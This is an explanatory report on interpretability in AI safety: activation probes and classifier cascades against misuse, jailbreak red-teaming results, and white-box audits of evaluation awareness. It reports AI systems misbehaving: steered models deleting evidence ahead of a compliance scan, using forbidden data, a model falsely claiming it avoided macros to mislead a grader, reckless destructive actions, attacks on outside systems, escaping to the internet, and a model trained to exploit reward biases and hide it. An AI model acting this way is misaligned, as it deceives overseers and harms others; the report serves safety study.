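Training an attention probe directly on long texts worked slightly better than the new design, but the training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe performed fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, and it cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain.

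In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and a missed attack counts two and a half times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The result is therefore not the share of requests that a method gets wrong. The team chose these weights because real attacks are rare and it wanted to block very few ordinary users. Earlier, it had given missed attacks only a fifth of their final weight. The design selected under the earlier weights flagged 0.21% of harmless short coding requests and missed 16.71% of short attacks, compared with 0.7% and 8.58% under the final weights. The company has to decide how many attacks to let through for the sake of convenience.

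Improving probes also takes little compute. The team saved Gemini's activations once and tried new designs on them without running the model again. It used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs. The best of these did about as well as the selected probe.

These results informed probes that Google has put into public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets rather than from that deployment.

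### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% is too high for a system that refuses every request it flags. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are attacks. At its error rates on short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only about 1.3% of the flagged requests would be attacks.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute handles the easy cases and passes the rest to one that needs more. Google's version has two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. If the score is in between, a language model reads the text and decides.

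Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash could make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. In the main results, the cascade's error was lowest when it passed about 8% of requests to Flash, but an appendix gives the figure as about 3%. Passing more requests to Flash increased the error, which can happen because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The error bars overlap here too, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

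### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

Anthropic already had a system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That version used language models to check requests and answers, which added 23.7% to computing costs, and it refused 0.38% more harmless queries.

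*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic rebuilt its classifier system. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This was harder to get past but used 50% more computing power than the system it replaced. Anthropic then built a cascade of two language models, the first about a third the size of the second. About 10% of traffic reached the larger model. The smaller one had to read everything, so it used about 77% of the total computing power.

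A probe was the natural replacement for the small model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with two open Google models. They take the larger one to have 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each. A linear probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

Running a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

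Anthropic's probe reads all the layers of the model it monitors, whereas Google's reads only one in the middle. Anthropic's probe also scores an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes training harder. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange can begin with harmless sentences. Treating every token equally in training would teach the probe to raise its score during those sentences.

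Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and concentrating the training on the positions with the highest averages. If *z* is the average score at a position, its share of the training is proportional to e^z. For three positions with average scores of −2, 0 and 4, the shares are about 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. The harmless opening therefore has little effect on training. This method also penalizes confident false alarms heavily, which suits a system that can cut off an answer after a single flag.

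In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. In the final system, a high probe score therefore sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier and never directly triggers a refusal. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45.

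Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or pairing two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' scores did with each other. So the probe seems to catch some things that a classifier reading the text misses, which makes it useful as a second monitor.

### What the Anthropic results show

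Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this shadow deployment, the company recorded the system's verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about one-fortieth of the computing power that the exchange classifier needed. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

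The probe probably contributed little to the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the cascade of two language models 0.036%, both without a probe. The final system therefore refused slightly more traffic than its two immediate predecessors, though still less than the original.

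The evidence that the probe made the system cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it made it safer. People recruited by Anthropic to attack the final system made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight test questions. Attackers had found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 1.7, so finding only one could easily be luck. Still, getting about the same protection at an eighth of the cost was enough reason for a company to install the probe.

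### The cost of checking a million exchanges

A simplified calculation shows where the savings come from. Suppose that a language-model classifier costs one unit per exchange, and that a probe costs a ten-thousandth of a unit. Checking a million exchanges then costs

classifier alone: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 units

probe alone: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 units

probe, with 2% sent to the classifier: 100 + 20,000 = 20,100 units

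The last figure is about 1/50 of the first, in line with Google's result, and the classifier accounts for nearly all of it. Doubling the probe's cost would raise the total only to 20,200, while doubling the number of exchanges it passes to the classifier would raise the total to 40,100. With a probe this cheap, a developer saves more money by making it more accurate, so that fewer exchanges reach the classifier, than by making it cheaper.

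The same calculation works for Anthropic's two cascades. A first-stage language model at a third of a unit, with 10% of exchanges passed on, costs

333,333 + 100,000 = 433,333 units

and the first stage makes up 77% of this, just as Cunningham and colleagues reported. A probe that passes on 5.5% costs 100 + 55,000 = 55,100 units, which is 7.9 times less. They reported a reduction of about 8 times.

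The headline ratios can't be compared because their baselines differ. Google's figure of 10,000 is for a probe alone, measured against a general language model that classifies every request. Anthropic's figure of 40 is for a whole system, including a second stage that uses more compute, measured against an exchange classifier built on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Part of that reduction came from a newer classifier and more efficient software. The 1% is a share of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.0, so the same safeguard would take up a larger share for a model that needs less compute.

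The drop from 23.7% to about 1% probably matters most in a company's decision to adopt, because a safeguard that hardly affects its prices is much easier to keep when rivals might do without one.

Probes can also save time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares a probe with publicly available safety classifiers on an ordinary graphics card. The classifiers that ran as separate language models took 50–90 milliseconds, while the probe added about 4 when it used activations the main model had already computed. One of those classifiers, WildGuard, was nearly perfect on the same test, so speed was a better reason than accuracy to prefer the probe.

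None of these figures include the cost of staff to collect the examples, choose the thresholds and connect the probe to the software that serves the model. At Google, a separate engineering group worked on adding probes to Gemini. But staff costs don't grow with every request, so the cost per request can be small for a company with heavy traffic.

### OpenAI and later Anthropic models

OpenAI had adopted the technique by July 2026, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* described "newly added activation classifiers" for Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family. The classifiers cover sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor that summarised the card, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. This is another cascade, in which the probe triggers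 a slower check.

OpenAI also reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That doesn't necessarily mean they stopped ten times more attacks, and the probes were only one of several changes. Because the extra blocking could inconvenience legitimate users, OpenAI let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Running a probe may take almost no compute, but testing whether the safeguards around a model hold up can take a lot. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for jailbreaks that worked across many requests.

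In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the GPT-5.6 classifiers were meant to detect cyber abuse, and said that the safeguards for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, built on them. So OpenAI kept the technique for a model it considered more dangerous.

Anthropic extended its probes from weapons to hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 previously unknown security flaws in testing, and when it was released, Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* reported that the company was deploying systems to monitor the model's internal activity as it answered. Claude Mythos Preview was even better at hacking. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of its system card, says Anthropic used probes to watch for three categories of cyber misuse. Anthropic also restricted access to partners it had vetted. Vetting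 complements the probes because many people with a good reason to use such a model would make requests that a probe can't easily distinguish from an attack.

### What these probes don't cover

A probe's performance depends on how its training examples were chosen and labelled. Google's training data contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn attacks. In tests, the selected probe missed 8.58% of the short attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks, while Flash missed 13.51%. The shortage of multi-turn training examples may be part of the reason. A probe's weights are also fitted to one model's activations, so each new model needs a new probe.

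Probes are still vulnerable to determined attackers, as both Kramár and colleagues and *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), a paper on combining probes with larger models, acknowledge.

The probes in these products guard against misuse by customers, which the companies already had strong reasons to prevent. Anthropic, for example, had introduced stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that its models would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. Adopting a cheaper way to do something already in the budget is an easy decision, so it is weaker evidence that a company would pay for a tool to look for a danger it isn't yet sure exists, such as a hidden aim in the model.

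For Astra, OpenAI distinguishes malicious people using the model from the model itself taking unauthorised actions. Its description of the released product's safeguards against unauthorised actions covers classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, but doesn't mention activations. OpenAI does use probes to monitor its own training runs, as the first stage of the system that caught a model reaching the live internet.

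A safeguard on customer traffic also does nothing where the company hasn't switched it on. After Claude models attacked outside computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic wrote that those tests lacked the cyber classifiers it ships with its products, which would have added a layer of defence.

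## Interpretability in safety audits before release

A developer can train probes on examples of the requests it wants to block. Before a launch, it also has to assess the model itself, including whether the model would sabotage its work, deceive users or follow harmful instructions. Because nobody has labelled examples of a new model's hidden aims, auditors rely mostly on behavioural tests and use interpretability to investigate whether the model would behave the same way outside those tests.

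One reason a model's good behavior in tests might not carry over to real use is evaluation awareness, the model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model declines to blackmail a fictional engineer because it recognizes that the scenario is fictional, the developer learns little about how it would treat a real engineer.

### What the auditors do

An audit usually starts from a strange episode in a transcript, or from a worrying concept such as "this is a test". The auditors read the model's activations with one or more tools and form a hypothesis about what is causing the behaviour. They then try to disprove it by steering the model to see if its behaviour changes, using a second tool, or going back to the behavioural evidence.

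A small case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows most of this. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes ignored its tools' output. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the mismatch, although its instructions were to report results accurately. This could have been deliberate deception or something more mundane.

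Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to turn the model's activations into sentences. These suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the code tool, and then went back to that stored answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They checked their interpretation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than the feature for 92 on the tool's result.

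The behavioural test had already found the problem, but a developer would respond quite differently to a lying model than to one that is overconfident in its arithmetic.

### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believed to be the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. Anthropic had noticed that, as training went on, the model remarked more and more often that it was being tested. It rarely did anything harmful when it said this. Discarding those transcripts and scoring the rest would not have helped if the model also recognised tests without saying so.

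Anthropic first compared the finished model with an earlier snapshot, a method called model diffing. It trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, and measured which features were more active in the finished model. On tests of misaligned behaviour, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. One that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content" had the largest increase on two of the four sets of tests. The activity of these features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

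One of those two sets consisted of "honeypots", artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave for some apparent benefit. For this set, the auditors measured activations only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have produced the result.

A second comparison used the scores that a model gives each possible next token before it picks one:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

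Setting α to 0 gives the new model unchanged, while setting it to 1 exaggerates whatever has changed since the old model, so a token whose score rose from 1.2 to 2.0 gets 2.8. Statements that a scenario was a test appeared more often, and earlier in the answer, with the exaggerated Sonnet 4.5 than with the real one. This method needs only output scores, not activations, which makes it grey-box in Casper and colleagues' terms.

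Both comparisons suggested that the model represented its situation as artificial, but not that this made any difference to its behaviour. To find out, the auditors tried to suppress the representation. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might have something to do with recognising a test. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one which described the model as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and one which described it as simply having a conversation. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gives a direction *v*. If *h* is the activation at some token and *s* is the chosen strength, the auditors replaced it with

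h′ = h − s × v

at every token. If *s* is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model writes nonsense. They adjusted it by trial and error and left out garbled transcripts.

Anthropic ran this on 100 honeypot prompts. Without steering, the model said in more than 80% of cases that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved.

| Model and steering | Misaligned actions on 100 prompts |
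|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, each of ten random features suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, each test-related direction suppressed | mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (the older model), unchanged | about 11% |

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays a company's assistant that has been sharing the company's techniques with students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused emphatically to delete the evidence. With one of the test-related directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. It hadn't mentioned a test in the normal run either, so silent recognition of the test may have contributed to its good behaviour.

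The random features are an important control because they show that not just any disturbance makes the model misbehave. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour, and Anthropic admits that the steering may simply have made it reason worse. A direction might also mix "this is a test" with "I should behave ethically", in which case suppressing it would remove some of both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

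Because the auditors tried 14 directions, chance probably inflated the largest effect slightly, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The unchanged model took no misaligned actions in 100 prompts. A model with a true misbehaviour rate of 3% would do that only about 5% of the time, so the unchanged model's rate was very likely below 3%.

The effect also depended a lot on the test. On 50 prompts that offered a chance to sabotage research, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few cases, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. The effect was largest on the honeypots, which closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that style.

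The auditors also tried longer conversations, in which another AI model played out a scenario over many turns. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". Normally it didn't use the data. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Across these conversations, the steered model mostly went along with bad instructions or leading situations, and it didn't start pursuing aims of its own.

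Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. This seems a fair reading, since even in the worst setting the model did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The behavioural result alone was a score of zero, and the audit gave Anthropic good reason to think that this score made the model look better than it was.

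### Later Claude models

Anthropic used the same general method on Claude Opus 4.5 and then on Opus 4.6. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a smaller effect. The auditors suppressed four test-related directions, and only the one that contrasted testing with conversation had much effect. Suppressing it moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the long simulated conversations, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. With this steering, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5. It almost never misbehaved on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, whichever direction the auditors suppressed.

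That last result doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would behave if it believed the blackmail scenario was real, because in many runs it apparently still recognised the test despite the steering. The auditors checked for this with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering almost eliminated explicit remarks about a test. It also reduced unspoken recognition, but the rate remained fairly high.

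The increase in misuse also has two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in real use than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. In that case it would run the same check on real users' requests, and the steering removed a working defence. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the card in *Claude Opus 4.6*, remarked that this shouldn't be so difficult to test. One could, for instance, look at whether the same representation is active when real users make harmful requests, and whether the model refuses more often when it is.

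The auditors also used steering to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. They suppressed the representations of testing and of refusal while Opus 4.6 answered questions on laboratory biology. If the model had been hiding knowledge, its score might have gone up, but it didn't change significantly. Anthropic calls this investigation preliminary, and the questions weren't the ones its safety policy requires.

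By April 2026, Anthropic's system cards regularly included evidence that models recognised tests without saying so. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural audits. Sometimes it also reasoned silently about how a grader would score its work. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. Readings of its activations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, but nothing in its written output did.

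Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later the same month and treated the white-box analysis in its system card as a continuation of the work on Mythos Preview. When the auditors suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, its deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than that of any earlier Claude model. Anthropic found this moderately concerning but still released the model.

In June, the card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

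Some outside readers think Anthropic is still too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company underestimates evaluation awareness in that model. It also points out that most of the AI judges belong to the same family as the model they are judging, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. White-box audits also have this second problem. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided whether each of the oracle's answers showed awareness of a test.

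### How natural language autoencoders work

SAE features and attribution graphs need a trained researcher to interpret them, which is a problem when a launch date is close. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that had produced the sentences in the arithmetic case. An NLA compresses an activation into English text, rather than the few features an SAE uses, and rebuilds the activation from that text.

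Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with the model they want to study, which they leave unchanged, and make two modified copies of it. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model reads some text, and the researchers record one activation, *h*, from a middle or late layer.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. In place of one token, the researchers insert *h* itself. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, *z*.
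3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only *z*. It has just the layers up to the one that *h* came from, and it produces its best guess at the original activation, *ĥ*.
4. The researchers calculate the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and update both copies to make it smaller.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because the correct output is known. Nobody knows the right description of an activation, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that let the reconstructor closely reproduce the activation.

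To see how well this works, the researchers compare the error with that of a lazy method which always guesses the average activation:

score = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of the lazy method)

If the lazy method's error is 0.5 and the NLA's is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few paragraphs of text preserved most of the variation in the activations but lost 20% to 40% of it.

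The rebuilding error can be low even if *z* makes no sense to a person. The two copies could end up using a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each, then trained both copies on these summaries first. That alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The later training also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

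They then checked for hidden codes by shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. The reconstructor still did almost as well, which suggests that it relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. While Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the NLA indicated that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. "Rabbit" disappeared and the model most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

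The most practical success was helping to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's output suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, long before it wrote a Russian word. This made the researchers suspect that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language, and they found data that matched. It's hard to see what they could have trained a probe to detect that would have led them to this data.

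### Measuring what a model doesn't say about tests

Auditors can also use NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted a response as showing evaluation awareness if a grader found that at least one of its descriptions referred to a test.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the tool, reports that its output suggested the model suspected a test 16% of the time when it was being tested for destructive actions while coding, although the model never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in conversations with real users.

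The comparison with real users matters because counting any one of 50 descriptions could easily produce false alarms. If each description had even a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the share of responses flagged by mistake would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39%. The figure for real users shows that the actual error rate is far lower than that, at least on ordinary conversations.

The percentages still don't measure how often the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens didn't include the short passage where it did so. But the measure rose or fell as expected when the researchers made test questions sound more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness. It is therefore better for comparing tests than for measuring how aware a model is.

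An auditor might learn the same thing more simply by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model, when asked, may work out something that hadn't occurred to it at the time, and a deceptive model may lie. Both reasons are reasonable, but the researchers haven't shown that the NLA gives better answers than asking does. They also acknowledge that an ordinary probe might be good enough.

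### The auditing benchmark

For a tougher trial, the researchers needed a model with a known secret, so they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have one. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, for instance, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

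An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the auditor. To win, it had to go beyond finding that the model put chocolate in everything and discover the root cause, which was that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them. The researchers varied the agent's tools, which included conversation with the model, an SAE, an NLA and a search through the training data.

According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE found features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA's output sometimes described a quirk as an instance of "known reward model biases" and occasionally named the Oxford study.

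The results were different when the agent could search the training data. NLAs still improved on the baselines when the agent had all the data, but when it had only the early data, which contained the Oxford documents, searching worked well and the NLA was, if anything, a distraction. Agents did better with the early data alone because, when given everything, they tended to search the later data, where they expected misalignment to come from. A developer has its own training data, so for this particular secret the best tool was a good search of the early data. NLAs have a greater advantage when no single document would reveal the problem.

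A success rate of 12–15% is also low for an audit that is supposed to protect people. A company could run the agent repeatedly. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be between

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72 and 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

compared with at most about 26% without the NLA. The trouble is that the company would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and no answer key. It would need some other way to recognise the right one.

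There are also smaller reasons for caution. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and the researchers had changed the grading rules so that an agent could win on evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules gave such evidence too little credit. They checked the grader against 22 reports that they graded by hand. The choice of layer also mattered, and in a real audit nobody would know in advance which layer to read. The text from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

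### Invented explanations

The main danger of NLAs is that their descriptions include fabricated details. In the couplet example, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as training continued.

An auditor can easily catch an invented phrase by checking the text, but has no original to compare with an invented motive, such as a plan to deceive the user. Because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, it may guess what a model in that situation would plausibly be thinking instead of reading what this model represents. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so it is much less able to make this kind of mistake.

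As a rule of thumb, the researchers trust an NLA's claims about the general theme more than its specific details. For example, its output might correctly identify the theme as Korean historical records but name the wrong source. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, so applying it to claims about a model's reasoning is partly an assumption. In practice, they treat the NLA as a source of hypotheses and try to confirm anything important by other means, as they did with the attribution graph in the arithmetic case.

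Computing costs also limit its use. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to cover all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training one for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, not counting preliminary training. A developer could afford to investigate a few hundred transcripts before a launch, but not to read everything.

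### Investigating attacks on real systems

Anyone investigating the attacks that Claude models made on outside computer systems during tests in 2026 would want to know whether the models understood that the systems were real. Evaluation awareness could make such attacks more likely, because a model that mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise might attack it because it expects no one to get hurt. A model that knows the server is real and attacks it anyway has a different fault, which the developer would have to fix differently, but the logs of the two models' actions could look the same.

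White-box tools suit this question, and a developer can use them after the event even if it didn't save the activations. As long as it still has the model's weights and the full transcript, it can recompute the activations by running the text through the model again. (This was presumably impossible in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI's researchers had lost access to the main model.) The length of the transcript is a harder problem, because agents can work for hours. Investigators using an NLA would have to choose which passages to read and might miss the important one, as happened with the random tokens in the blackmail test.

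If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 represented its reckless actions as transgressive at the time, then ignorance doesn't fully explain them, and telling the model the rules more clearly may not help much. But this finding comes from an assessment before release, and doesn't show what any model represented during a particular real attack. Anthropic's interpretability team gave attacks like these as a reason for its new priorities in December 2026, so it evidently thinks this work still needs doing.

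### Anthropic's roadmap goal

For part of 2026, Anthropic had a public goal of running systematic alignment assessments that used both interpretability and other methods. The goal was in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of intentions meant partly to put pressure on the company itself. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old entries, contains the version set on 19 February, with a target date of 1 October. In that version, Anthropic would aim for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and would test the whole process on models that it had deliberately made misaligned.

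The assessments would take place before the company publicly releases any model significantly more capable than those in its previous risk report. For models used only inside the company, they could follow within a reasonable period after deployment.

Anthropic had high confidence in achieving the other parts of this goal, but only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts. It warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished by the initial release date. Some of the work can start early. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually trained their NLAs from early snapshots of Claude models, and the NLAs seemed to carry over to other versions, though the team didn't study this carefully. Interpreting the results for a finished model still takes time. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review its alignment assessment of Opus 4.7, and the review commented on the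 time pressure under which the company had produced the assessment.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment. In the same entry, it reported that interpretability methods had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from them. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models and published the findings, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also tried an additional check of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely.

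The October entry can reasonably be read as a success or as a retreat. Anthropic seems to use interpretability more than it did in February, when it reported in the Opus 4.6 card having "experimented" with such methods. But including interpretability in every card is easier than learning something from it that behavioural tests couldn't reveal, and the entry doesn't directly address whether Anthropic has done that. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment and the language bug suggest that it sometimes has.

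The only firm promise left from this goal is to keep the public constitution up to date. Elsewhere in the roadmap, without mentioning interpretability, Anthropic says it still expects to be consistently running systematic alignment audits by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams. It thinks they could plausibly do so as soon as early 2027.

### What other developers' cards can show

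OpenAI and Google DeepMind also read activations, but they use probes to detect known kinds of misuse or misbehaviour as it happens. Anthropic instead uses steering experiments to check whether a good test result still holds when the model is less aware of being tested.

A system card is only a partial record of what a company did. The summary of the Opus 4.6 card names activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features among the interpretability methods Anthropic used. It doesn't name NLAs, although the paper published three months later describes their use in the same audit. So if a card from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI contains no white-box audit, the company may still have done one and kept it private, perhaps to protect its methods or because the results were unclear.

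The difference between auditing privately and not auditing matters less for an outsider deciding whether to trust a release than for judging how far adoption has spread, because a private audit gives outsiders no evidence they can check. If Anthropic's rivals do similar work without publishing it, counting system cards would make Anthropic look further ahead than it is.

### Whether a finding has stopped a release

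A developer could respond to a bad white-box result by retraining the model, restricting who can use it, or delaying or cancelling the launch. The best evidence that such results influence developers comes from faults that Anthropic found during development. For example, knowing that mistranslated training data had caused a model to switch languages gave the company something specific to correct.

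Anthropic did not withhold any of the following four models because of interpretability findings. It released Sonnet 4.5 after finding that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, but none that affected its assessment of whether to deploy the model. It released Opus 4.7 despite a result that it found moderately concerning. It held Mythos Preview back from general release because of the model's hacking ability, not because of anything in its activations.

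These decisions may well have been sensible. Even at its worst, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than the model it replaced, so keeping the old model on the market would not have made anyone safer. However, the roadmap goal committed Anthropic only to running the audits and publishing its findings. It didn't specify any result that would make Anthropic hold a model back, so it is difficult to say in advance how bad a finding would have to be. The most informative case would be a model that passes its behavioural tests but does badly once the auditors suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which partly fit that description.

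## Interpretability inside training

By the time a developer audits a model before release, the model is nearly finished. A developer who finds a problem then has to launch the model anyway or redo much of the work. Hubinger hoped that developers would use interpretability earlier, during training, and he cared about this use more than any other.

Developers can use interpretability inside training in three ways. They can monitor a training run by reading the model's activations, much as they might by reading transcripts. They can use the model's internals to work out what caused a fault, then change the training data or the practice tasks, which researchers call environments. Or they can include an interpretability tool's score in the training objective, so that training pushes the model towards activations that the tool scores well.

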